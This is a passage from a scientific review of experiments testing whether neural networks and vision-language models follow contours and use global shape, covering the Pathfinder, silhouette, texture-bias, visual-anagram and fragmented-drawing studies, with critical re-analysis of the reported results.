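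In another experiment, the team placed photographs of varying contrast behind the lines, hoping that a network trained on these harder pictures would learn a more general rule. Its accuracy changed on some of the altered sets, so the training pictures influenced which changes the network could handle. People also saw such backgrounds, but the study reports only their scores on plain grey.

### A shortcut inside 33 pixels

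Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33 to find out how much of the task a viewer could do without following the outline. BagNet-33 is a version of ResNet-50 in which each unit in the last convolutional layer receives information from a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. The network calculates how strongly each patch points to "open" or "closed" and combines the results. It still scored close to 90%.

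The researchers could map the evidence from each patch, and the maps revealed a shortcut:

1. Each straight piece of a flanker was at least 32 pixels long, but a side of the main outline could be much shorter.
2. If an open outline had a short side next to its gap, a single patch could contain that whole side, from its corner to its loose end.
3. A complete flanker could not produce such a patch, so the short side had to belong to the main outline.
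4. A closed outline has no loose ends, so the picture had to be open.
5. If no patch contained a short side with a loose end, "closed" was the better guess.

None of these steps involves following the outline. The shortcut fails when both sides next to the gap are long, which may explain many of BagNet's errors.

Another test suggests that ResNet-50 did not use the same shortcut. In this test, each two-piece flanker had one long and one short piece, so short sides with loose ends appeared in closed pictures too. ResNet-50 did well on these pictures, but BagNet failed. ResNet-50 may have used a slightly larger cue, such as a loose end followed by two corners. This would also show that the outline was open, because no flanker had more than one corner. This is a guess, and the study did not determine how ResNet-50 solved the task.

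### The five checks

Funke and colleagues propose five checks for comparisons between people and machines. Their own experiment passes some of them better than others.

BagNet differs from ResNet-50 mainly in how much of the picture each unit covers, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that property fairly well. But the two networks also had different training, which could account for some of the other differences between them. ResNet-50 went through a fixed set of pictures 10 times, while BagNet received new pictures in each of 100 rounds.

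They should also match the conditions for people and machines. The mismatch is the experiment's weakest point, given the different viewing times and the choice between two pictures. People also had only 48 practice trials, although they received feedback after every answer in the main experiment.

People probably tell closed outlines from open ones by contour integration, but BagNet gets most of the answers right without it. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that a network integrates contours.

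The fourth check is whether a result holds beyond the original pictures. The network was tested on the altered sets, and its results there are the reason to doubt that it learned a general idea of closedness. Testing people on all 15 sets would have made the comparison much stronger.

Finally, researchers should avoid judging networks from a human point of view. Funke and colleagues matched the open and closed pictures carefully but still left in a cue that no person would think of using. The same bias could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a network lacks the concept of a closed outline because it fails on thick lines, when it might still follow thin ones around a gap. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that the failures do not prove that the network lacks the concept.

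### Pathfinder

Two years earlier, *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) had introduced Pathfinder, a task that offers fewer local clues. Each image contains two long, curved, dashed paths, several shorter distractor paths and two small circles. The circles mark either both ends of one long path or one end of each, and the network has to decide whether a path connects them. Since each circle is at the end of a long path in both cases, the patch around it reveals little about the answer.

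The paths had 6, 9 or 14 dashes, and there were a million images for each length. Convolutional networks struggled with the longer paths for two reasons. A unit can relate one end of a long path to the other only if the network has large filters or many layers. The paths also have no fixed shape, and the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with length, so a network that recognises paths by storing typical shapes must store more of them as the paths get longer.

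Linsley and colleagues tested networks with one, three or five layers in the stage that extracts features. Those with one layer did no better than chance on 9 or 14 dashes. Most with three layers could manage 9 dashes, but only the five-layer network with the largest filters came close to solving 14. The much deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also failed.

But ResNet-152, a feedforward network, solved the task in the study, as did three feedforward networks designed to label every pixel of an image. These networks had about 200 to 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent one that Linsley and colleagues proposed.

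### What recurrent connections changed

The proposed network, called the hGRU, has a single recurrent layer that updates its activity up to eight times. At each step, every unit exchanges signals with units at nearby positions through horizontal connections, which link units within the same layer. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update is

new activity = (1 − g) × old activity + g × proposed activity

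The proposed activity depends on signals from neighbouring units, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old activity to replace. As the network learned Pathfinder, units that respond to aligned dashes began to strengthen each other's activity, while other connections suppressed the clutter. Activity can therefore spread from dash to dash along a path. The network needed 4 steps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 steps for 9 dashes and 8 steps for 14 dashes. People also take longer when the two ends of a curve are farther apart.

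The hGRU's accuracy hardly fell as the paths grew longer. Recurrence made this possible with few parameters, because the network uses the same connections at every step instead of learning a new layer for each stretch of path. But Funke and colleagues point out that any recurrent network with a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward one with one layer per step. Recurrence may make a task easier to learn without being necessary for it.

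They demonstrated this with another set of 23 problems, some of which ask whether two shapes are the same. Small feedforward networks had failed on these, and other researchers had taken the failure as evidence that feedback was important. A ResNet-50 scored above 90% on every problem after training on 28,000 images for each.

Feedback can also travel from later layers to earlier ones. Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, compared these top-down connections with horizontal ones on Pathfinder and on a similar task in which the two marks lie on overlapping, distorted letters. Horizontal connections alone were enough for the paths but not for the harder letter images, while top-down connections alone gave the opposite result. A network with both kinds solved both tasks. Its answers also matched people's judgements of individual images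 better than the answers of ResNets and a U-Net did, although the U-Net was one of the designs that had solved Pathfinder in 2018. This agreement doesn't show that people use the same connections.

### Transformers catch up

*Long Range Arena* (2020), a set of benchmarks for transformers that process long sequences, included a version of Pathfinder with images of 32 by 32 pixels. The model receives the 1,024 pixels as a single sequence, so it has to learn which pixels were above or below one another. This makes the task less like seeing, so the scores should not be compared with human ones.

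A standard transformer scored 71.4% on this version, where chance is 50%, and failed completely on Path-X, a version with 16,384 pixels. Researchers responded to such results by designing new architectures. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, showed that much of the problem was the training. They hid half the pixels in the task's own training images and trained the transformer to restore them, then trained it to answer the question. With the same architecture and no extra images, its accuracy rose to 88.5% on Pathfinder and 87.7% on Path-X. A larger transformer reached 94.2% and 93.0%. MEGA, a specialised design, had already scored 96.0% and 98.0%.

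A new design can look better than it is when it is compared only with transformers that were not first trained to restore pixels. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reports 88.43% on Pathfinder for its new architecture. That is far above the scores of older transformers but about the same as the standard transformer's score after that training.

### Feedforward networks that do join contours

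Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, retested ordinary convolutional networks with much better controls. Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path, and in the others the same 12 pointed in random directions. A linear decoder using AlexNet's ordinary ImageNet features detected the path with at most 68% accuracy. Fine-tuning the network on the task raised accuracy to 94.3%, without any recurrent connections.

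To look for the kind of shortcut that BagNet had found, the team moved the patches sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels. This kept neighbours close together and similar in direction but broke the smooth line, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. The team also built versions of AlexNet whose convolutional units covered only small areas. Accuracy at the last convolutional layer was 52% when the units covered 11-pixel squares and 71% when they covered 33-pixel squares, against 89% for the standard network. Small areas had been enough for most of the closed-contour task, but this task required units that covered several patches along the path.

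Seventy-eight people did the same task, and their accuracy fell as the paths became more sharply curved. A network fine-tuned on many degrees of curvature did well even on the sharp curves, but the strength of its response to each image correlated only weakly with human accuracy, at 0.19. A network fine-tuned only on gentle curves, with a turn of 20 degrees between neighbouring patches, reached 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.79 that the human data allowed. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference in how closely they matched people came from their training.

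### Following lines in 2026

Current vision-language models can describe complicated photographs, but several studies found that they have trouble following a line. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) asked models which component a wire on a circuit board led to. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model was right 27% of the time. Most models did better when each wire had its own colour, because they could match colours without tracing the wire.

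In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the crossings and still found frequent errors. In one test, the model had to list eight coloured dots in the order they appear along a single line that spirals outwards. GPT-5.4 got 94.7% of the sequences right when the turns of the spiral were far apart but 20.3% when they were close together, while people's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%. As the spacing tightened, most models jumped from one turn to the next more often.

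Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, but most other models gained little. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 listed the dots along the line when the turns were widely spaced, but tried to work out the dots' order from the geometry of the rings when they were tight. A model that succeeds in this second way is using a different method to reach the answer, as BagNet did, though a sounder one.

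The difficulty seems to begin before the language part of the model. Hong and colleagues fitted linear decoders to the image encoder's activity for a single dot in Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model. The decoders could always recover the dot's own colour. They recovered the colour of the next dot on the path 57.0% of the time with no other paths nearby, 48.4% with one and 36.6% with two. Tartaglini and Lepori had found attention heads in vision transformers that respond to continuous outlines, but such heads evidently don't guarantee that a model can follow one line among several.

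Other features of the picture matter too. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) varied how often a path crossed itself, how winding it was and how many other lines were nearby. In a separate test of reading order, models tended to go from left to right, which could produce correct answers on some paths without any tracing.

The test closest to the closed-contour experiment is one of 17 tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The task is to count the closed loops in a tangle of curves, which an image generator had turned into realistic pictures of objects such as ropes. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got none of the five pictures right, while three people got all of them right. Five pictures is a very small sample, and only exact counts were marked correct. The image generator could also have broken or joined a loop by mistake,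 but the perfect human scores make that unlikely.

Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped on many of the other tasks. Claude Fable 5's score on the whole test rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. But it and the two other models with these tools still failed on all five tangles. On one maze, a model's program treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and so connected two openings that the hedge separated. The model accepted the answer even though it had a picture of the route its program had drawn through the hedge.

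## Changing the edges or the arrangement of a shape

A viewer has to register how the parts of a shape fit together as well as follow its outline. Erasing parts of the outline is a poor test of this because each gap damages both the local features beside it and the global shape. Several experiments have instead changed either the local features or the global shape while preserving the other. Their results led to the strong claim that convolutional networks recognise objects from local pieces of contour, without using the overall shape. This claim describes the networks of 2018 fairly well, but parts of it do not hold for newer models.

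### Rearranged and jagged silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues, who also tested AlexNet on Kanizsa squares, used six black silhouettes that VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, could already classify: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which kept most local edges but destroyed the overall form. In the other, they kept the overall form but cut small sawtooth notches into the outline.

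VGG-19's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five most probable out of 1,000. Ten people viewed the rearranged silhouettes and another ten viewed the jagged ones, and they wrote down what they saw. Each group's silhouettes were mixed with 24 ordinary silhouettes of other objects.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19 | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
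| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The human scores for unaltered silhouettes come from the 24 other objects. The article gives 23% in one place where the table has 28%, but its scores for the six objects average 28%.

People found the rearranged silhouettes very hard and the jagged ones easy, while VGG-19 did the reverse, so the general difficulty of the pictures can't explain the network's results. Either result alone would be weak evidence. Success on the rearranged silhouettes might only mean that the researchers had not moved the parts far enough to matter, and failure on the jagged ones might only mean that any unfamiliar damage defeats the network. A network that detects familiar pieces of contour, wherever they are, would produce both results.

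The sizes of the effects are also consistent with this. Rearranging the parts cut the probability that VGG-19 assigned to the correct label by a factor of about 2.3, while jagged edges cut it by a factor of about 59.

Some details complicate this contrast slightly. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged silhouettes as poodles, terriers or other curly-haired dogs, so the notches may have disrupted recognition partly by resembling fur. The rearranged hammer still had its whole claw, a much larger feature than a short piece of edge. Every participant remarked that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their kind, and one saw "pieces of a broken guitar" in the violin. Some people may have recognised the parts but declined to name the object, whereas the network always outputs a ranking of labels.

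The six objects were also ones that VGG-19 classified well. In a larger set of 40 black silhouettes, it ranked the correct label in its top five for 20. That fell to 9 when the same shapes were red, 7 when they were white on black, and 3 when they were reduced to outlines. One of the 40 was a bear with a straightened outline, much like Attneave's cat. People recognised it easily, but VGG-19 gave "bear" a probability of 0.03%, less than the 0.1% expected from guessing, and its top five included "warplane" and "stretcher".

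### Texture bias

Photographs also have surface detail, which a network can use instead of any kind of shape. Texture bias is the tendency to classify an object by its surface pattern when the pattern and shape match different objects. Geirhos and others popularized the idea in 2018 with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture.

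Baker and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG-19, using 40 silhouettes filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network's first choice matched the shape 5 times and the texture 4 times, so it usually named neither. It gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40 pictures. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The group's later summary, that the networks classified these pictures by texture, oversimplifies these results.

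Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images. The "texture" in them often contains recognisable bits of contour, and it covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. In addition, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

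Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the researchers cut each photograph into 9 tiles and shuffled them. With 36 smaller tiles, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, which agrees with the silhouette experiment.

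Their figures don't establish that local shape matters more than texture, though. By their own measures, the smoothing removed about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles removed over 80% of the shape. The comparison between people and networks on the same pictures is more reliable, and it also shows that people don't always need an intact arrangement. They recognised shuffled photographs far better than rearranged silhouettes, presumably because the tiles still had colour and texture.

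*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard models still favour texture in cue-conflict images, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) repeats the criticism that these images mix texture and shape cues. It also counts distinctive local structures as shape, since an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles and differ only in their details. By that definition, a model can have a strong "shape bias" even if it ignores how the parts of an object fit together.

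### Circles made of corners

Circles and squares allow a cleaner test because they have only a few local features. In 2020, Baker, Lu and colleagues trained AlexNet to distinguish the two, using 16,000 white outlines of many sizes in many positions (*Local features and global shape information in object classification*). They retrained only the final layer in one version, which had an error rate of 1.7% on new circles and squares, and the whole network in another, which had an error rate of 1.0%.

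The researchers then built eight figures in which the details of the outline conflicted with the overall shape. Four were circles whose outline was a chain of right-angled corners, and four were squares whose outline was a chain of half-circles. Both versions of AlexNet labelled all four squares as circles and the two large circles as squares. They labelled only the two small circles correctly. VGG-19 gave the same eight answers.

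Six of the eight answers therefore matched the parts rather than the overall shape. But six of the eight answers were "circle", so a network that called most strange figures circles would have produced nearly the same result. The best evidence that the network relied on the parts comes from the two large circles made of corners, which it called squares. A preference for "circle" can't explain those two answers.

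The team also removed the corners from ordinary squares, and AlexNet still classified them as squares with high confidence. Straight edges were evidently enough for the network to recognize a square, which is consistent with ResNet-18's results after moderate corner deletion.

Training on stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the styles of different artists so that texture no longer predicts the label, did not solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained on such images learned to separate circles from squares with 97.5% accuracy, but it then labelled almost every unusual figure a circle, including a rhombus and a figure built entirely from pieces of rectangles. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a lack of sensitivity to global shape. But it is hardly evidence that the network relied on local features, because it should then have labelled a figure made of straight lines and right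 angles a square.

Perhaps the networks used local features only because nothing in their training discouraged it. To test this, the researchers made new training figures with outlines made of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars. Each kind of element appeared equally often in circles and squares, so the networks could not identify the shape from the elements alone. AlexNet learned this task almost perfectly. Its answers then matched the overall shape on six of the eight contradictory figures, up from two, and VGG-19's matched on four.

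That looks like success, but three further tests on AlexNet cast doubt on it:

- The researchers placed short lines along invisible circles and squares and pointed each line in a random direction. The network recognised 1,350 of 1,369 circles but only 59 of 1,369 squares. The article reports this as 59.3% accuracy, but the counts give 51.5%, which is close to guessing. The total appears to have two digits swapped, 2,378 for 2,738.
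- They broke up the four figures whose answers had improved and scattered the pieces. The answers stayed the same, with no reliable change in confidence.
- They built a circle from fewer, larger corners. The network called it a square with 84.6% confidence.

Baker and colleagues think the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which cover a large area and blur fine detail. Such a filter responds to a chain of small corners much as it does to a smooth curve, so it can detect part of a circle without any information about where the other parts are. If the corners are too large to blur, the network should answer "square" again, and it did. Retraining the whole network gave almost the same answers as retraining only the final layer, so ImageNet training had probably produced these coarse filters already.

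The scattered pieces are the least convincing of the three tests because they still included long stretches of curve, and a person who had to answer "circle" or "square" might well have called them a circle too. The study had no human participants, so we can only guess how people would answer. Nobody would expect them to mistake a circle made of corners for a square, but their answers to scattered pieces are much harder to guess.

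### Relations between shapes

The position of one part relative to another is a relation, and the same group wondered whether the networks had trouble with relations in general. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* tested three relations. In the first task, the network had to decide whether two blobs of different sizes in a picture had the same shape. In the second, it had to decide whether a red dot lay inside the only closed outline among 22 loose curves. In the third, it had to decide whether a polygon marked with a red dot had more or fewer sides than the other polygon in the picture.

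A high score on new pictures of familiar figures may only mean that a network has learned those figures. The researchers therefore also tested figures of other kinds, for which the same rule still gave the right answer. Guessing would score 50% throughout. These are the results when training could change the whole network:

| Task | Network | Familiar kinds of figure | New kinds of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
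| Same or different | AlexNet | 82.2% | 58% (new blobs), 50% (rectangles) |
| Same or different | ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 45% (new blobs), 50% (rectangles) |
| Inside or outside | AlexNet | 74.0% | 63% (wavier outlines), 65% (squares), 57% (larger outlines) |
| Inside or outside | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 76.7% (wavier outlines), 59.7% (squares), 60.0% (larger outlines) |
| More or fewer sides | AlexNet | 99.7% | 50% (6, 8 and 10 sides) |
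| More or fewer sides | ResNet-50 | 100% | 50% (6, 8 and 10 sides) |

Each transfer test for the first two tasks had only 60 pictures, so a score between about 37% and 63% could come from guessing. Only ResNet-50's 76.7% on wavier outlines is clearly above that range. When training changed only the final layer, AlexNet scored 54.4% on same or different, 51.0% on inside or outside and 84.4% on the polygons. So ordinary ImageNet training had given AlexNet features that were useful for the polygons but of little use for the other two tasks.

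The polygon result is the clearest example of a network mastering a task without learning the rule. Training used only triangles, squares and pentagons, whose corners measure 60, 90 and 108 degrees. The researchers suggest that the network learned from these angles. In training, a dot near a 108-degree corner always meant "more", and a dot near a 60-degree corner always meant "fewer". The answer depended on the other polygon only when the dot was near a square. This would also explain the errors on hexagons, octagons and decagons, whose corners are all wider than a pentagon's. The fully retrained AlexNet answered "more" for every one of them.

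For the inside-or-outside task, the team moved the dot to every possible position in a picture and recorded AlexNet's output. The network classified the dot as inside almost everywhere within the closed outline, but also in several regions outside it. Those regions didn't match places where the loose curves nearly closed, so it is unclear what the network had learned.

People learned the tasks from 150 examples, with only right-or-wrong feedback after each answer. Six people did each of the first two tasks. They reached about 90% on same or different and were nearly perfect on inside or outside, and their accuracy did not fall reliably on new figures. With so few people, a modest drop could go undetected, but not one as large as AlexNet's fall from 99.7% to 50%.

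People found the polygons harder. Most of the 12 participants scored above 85% both at the end of training and on the new polygons. One participant learned the training polygons well but transferred little of that learning to the new ones, which suggests that this person memorised combinations, much as the networks may have done.

The study concludes that convolutional networks don't separate a relation from the particular things it relates, and that larger networks may not fix this. However, the same-or-different training used 20,000 pictures but only 20 different blobs, which weakens the conclusion because the networks could easily solve the task by memorising the blobs.

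Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, used 1,200 different objects in training and got a very different result. They took a vision transformer trained with CLIP on captioned photographs and fine-tuned it on pairs of squiggly outlines. It then classified pairs of handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographed objects as same or different with an average accuracy of 97.8%, although its fine-tuning had included none of these.

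When the same transformer was trained on pairs of photographs, it scored 50% on squiggles, which is chance. A model can learn to compare photographs by colour or texture, which doesn't help it compare plain outlines, whereas training on outlines forces it to compare shapes.

This test was easier in one respect, because two "same" objects were identical down to the pixel, while the matching blobs in the other study could differ in size. One of the five training runs with squiggles did much worse than the rest. Still, a model that had only memorised squiggles could not have scored 97.8% on other kinds of object. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP averaged 83.9% after learning from squiggles and 88.9% after learning from handwritten characters, so convolution doesn't prevent this kind of transfer.

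### One set of pieces, two animals

A rearranged picture of a camel no longer depicts anything, so a network that still labels it a camel is arguably giving the best available answer. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by using 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

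They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step it calculates how to make the picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both changes. The set has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly:

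configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that considers only which pieces are present will give the same answer for both pictures, so it can't get both right. This makes the score stricter than the silhouette test, although any other difficulty with these painted animals also lowers it. A model that recognised 41% of the individual pictures would score about 17% if its errors were unrelated.

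Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.61%, while a transformer of the same size trained with SigLIP, a method that matches images with text, scored 77.78%. The two transformers had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.35% and 74.96%. The highest-scoring models were all trained with SigLIP, the similar method EVA-CLIP, or DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or text. The best came close to the human score. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from nine icons.

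Self-attention can't explain the difference between the two transformers, since both use it. Likely causes include the training method and the amount of training data. SigLIP models learn from far more images than ImageNet contains, and the amount of data mattered most in the comparison of four-sided figures.

Stylised training, training on images altered to cause errors, and keeping only the strongest activity in each layer all made models favour shape in cue-conflict images, but none improved the anagram score much. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised the shape-bias score about as much as stylised training did, without any change to the models. This supports one of Burgert's objections.

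### Inside the better models

To find out how the better models recognise the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in a DINOv2 model that scored 61.11%. In one layer at a time, they let each image patch use information only from patches within one or two steps of it, or only from patches farther away. Blocking distant patches lowered the score sharply, especially in the middle layers, while blocking nearby ones made little difference. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels depended less on distant patches.

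The model therefore needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, though not always from another piece of the anagram. Each piece is between four and five patches wide, so two patches three steps apart can belong to the same piece.

A second test compared the models' internal vectors for three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each. Some showed different animals made of the same pieces, some showed different animals made of different pieces, and some showed the same animal made of different pieces. The influence of the pieces is

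piece influence = similarity(same pieces, different animals) − similarity(different pieces, different animals)

In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar vectors. Past the middle of the network, the vectors for pictures of the same animal started to become more similar, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity more than the animal did, even in the last layer. Across all the models, those with higher anagram scores tended to be influenced less by the pieces in the last layer (correlation −0.70) and more by the animal (0.80).

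The seams between neighbouring pieces can create new local features, such as the edge of an ear. A model might recognise the animals from these features without using the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose units cover at most 33 pixels. The BagNets scored between 1.38% and 5.5%, so small features at the seams are not enough to recognise the animals. This test can't rule out the use of features that span two or three pieces, because they are larger than any BagNet unit can cover.

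### What no longer holds for newer models

The best DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models can name two different animals made of the same pieces, and in EVA-CLIP the arrangement influences the final layers more than the pieces do. The broadest claim from the earlier studies, that networks trained to recognise objects have no information about how the parts are arranged, is therefore wrong for these models. In 2020, Baker and colleagues suspected that feedforward convolutional networks would not learn to use the arrangement of parts if local contours were enough to identify the object. Transformers are also feedforward, and ordinary photographs contain many local clues, yet some of these models learned to use the arrangement.

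CLIP-trained transformers can apply "same" and "different" to new kinds of object, and a CLIP-trained convolutional network can do so to a lesser extent, so the claim that networks can't do this is also too broad.

In 2018, Baker and colleagues saw no obvious way for a convolutional network to represent which side of an edge belongs to the object. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that simple classifiers could identify that side from the activity of most of the transformers tested. For several transformers, random textures did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy. The study did not compare the models directly with people.

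These exceptions don't apply to every recent model, or even every transformer. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored only seven percentage points above ResNet-50 on the anagrams, so replacing convolution with self-attention is not enough. A standard network trained on ImageNet labels, like those in most of the polygon and closure experiments, probably still relies heavily on local contour.

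None of the studies of newer models repeated the tests of jagged silhouettes, inside versus outside, or more versus fewer sides. Counting a polygon's sides is a related task for vision-language models, but it also involves the language part of the model. The circle made of large corners would be especially useful to try on DINOv2 or SigLIP because no single part of it looks round. Results on the anagrams don't show whether a model uses the whole outline of a wolf or recognises a head spread across three pieces.

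## Fragmented drawings shown to 50 people and 1,038 models

Visual anagrams keep the animals' fur and shading, so each piece still contains a lot of detail. Lonnqvist and colleagues removed nearly all detail from pictures of everyday objects, leaving only scattered marks along the edges. They tested 50 people and 1,038 models on the same pictures, in what seems to be the largest experiment of this kind. Most models did much worse than people, and the few that came close had learned from billions of images. The researchers concluded that networks may learn contour integration from data, without connections designed for it.

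### Dots and segments

The objects belonged to 12 categories: truck, cup, bowl, binoculars, glasses, hat, pan, sewing machine, shovel, banana, boot and lamp. In a pilot study, 46 other people named similar objects in their own words, and at least 90% of them agreed on the name for each category. The experiment used photographs without backgrounds, showing four different objects per category.

To find the contours, a program measured how well each point of a photograph matched an edge at each angle. It used two small striped filters that differ only in where their stripes fall:

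contour strength = √(first response² + second response²)

One filter responds best to a thin line and the other to a border between light and dark, so the combined value is high for either. The program then placed fragments on a black background, mostly where the contours were strong. Since the filters respond to any sharp change in brightness, some fragments probably marked edges inside the object as well as its outline.

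The fragments were either dots or short segments that followed the contour. The researchers call the dots phosphenes, after the spots of light that a visual prosthesis can produce. The fullest pictures had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping. The number of fragments varied over nine levels, from 12% of that maximum to 100%, and each level had about 30% more fragments than the one before.

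Half the participants saw dots and the other half saw segments. Everyone started with the sparsest pictures, worked up to the fullest, and then saw complete contours and colour photographs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask for another 200, and the participant then chose one of the 12 names. Each person completed 528 trials, one for each of the 11 versions of 48 objects.

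### How accuracy grew with the number of fragments

Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of fragments. If x is the percentage of fragments shown and ln is the natural logarithm, the fitted curves are

people: accuracy = 0.29 ln x − 0.51

models with a fitted decoder: accuracy = 0.09 ln x + 0.03

zero-shot models: accuracy = 0.04 ln x − 0.03

The zero-shot models had to use the ImageNet labels they already knew, which the team grouped under the 12 categories. In the other test, a linear decoder read the model's internal activity after training on 120 fragmented pictures at each level. The curves give these values:

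| Fragments shown | People | Models with decoder | Zero-shot models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |
| Gain from doubling the fragments | 20 points | 6 points | 3 points |

Chance level is 8.3%. The accuracies could be off by up to three percentage points because the published coefficients have only two decimals. With 12% of the fragments visible, the models with decoders were slightly more accurate than people, but people overtook them at about 15%. People needed 27% of the fragments to match the accuracy the average model with a decoder reached with all of them.

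Lonnqvist and colleagues write that models shown 35% of the fragments were "barely above chance" even with decoders. But in their own curve, these models reach 35% accuracy, about four times chance. The description fits the zero-shot models much better.

Neither test is quite fair. The decoders were trained on pictures with the same number of fragments as the test pictures, which probably explains their lead at 12%, whereas people had only 24 practice trials with unrelated objects. But ten training pictures per category is very few, so a decoder may have missed information that was present in the network. Its score is better evidence of how well the objects can be recognised from the network's activity than of how well the network would recognise them without a decoder.

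Some of the zero-shot failures may have had little to do with fragments. A model that recognised every photograph and every complete contour, and guessed on the 18 fragmented sets, would average 17.5%. The 75 zero-shot ResNets averaged 12% over all conditions, so as a group they must have done badly on the intact pictures too. That is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that most models were near ceiling on intact pictures. Some of the ResNets were probably small networks that the team had trained on very few images. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster by the same team, acknowledges that some networks did poorly even on complete contours.

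### The advantage of segments

Both people and models recognised more objects from segments than from dots. The researchers express the difference as Cohen's d, which divides it by the spread of individual scores:

d = (mean accuracy with segments − mean accuracy with dots) / standard deviation

The value of d was about 1.96 for people, 1.55 for models with decoders and 0.84 for zero-shot models. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.96 means that a randomly chosen person who saw segments would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw dots about 92% of the time. The equivalent figure is 86% for models with decoders and 72% for zero-shot models.

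Lonnqvist and colleagues treat this advantage as a sign of contour integration, because people join fragments much more easily when their directions line up. They call the difference in accuracy a model's integration bias. A model that recognises 60% of the segment pictures and 50% of the dot pictures has an integration bias of 10 points.

However, a viewer could also use the directions of the segments without joining them. A shovel has a long handle with parallel edges, so many of its segments point the same way, while those of a bowl point in many directions. Moving the segments slightly sideways off the contour, as Doshi and colleagues did with striped patches, would test whether viewers use this mix of directions, because the mix would stay the same.

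In people, the advantage of segments over dots was almost the same at every level and grew slightly as the pictures filled up. The sparsest pictures were so hard that there was little room for any advantage to appear. Otherwise, one might expect segments to help most in those pictures, because closely spaced dots already show which way a contour runs.

In *Categorical object properties outweigh local visual information in object recognition*, Scialom, Merchant and colleagues (2024) apparently used the same human experiment to find the smallest number of fragments people needed to recognize each object. People needed fewer segments than dots, but the researchers report that the object's category had a much larger effect. Partial eta squared was 0.65 for category and 0.12 for fragment type. This measure is the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation.

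The published test statistics do not support such a clear ranking. The usual formula gives 0.63 for category, close to the reported value, but 0.84 for fragment type. This is probably because the result depends on which kind of unexplained variation the effect is compared with. Segments helped very consistently from person to person, but their effect was small compared with the variation between individual trials. That would also explain the large Cohen's d, which compares people's average scores over hundreds of trials.

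### Training data and architecture

Lonnqvist and colleagues used 528 networks that others had trained and trained another 514 themselves. These add up to 1,042, four more than the reported total of 1,038. They wanted to compare models with very different amounts of experience, so the training sets ranged from about 500 images to 5 billion.

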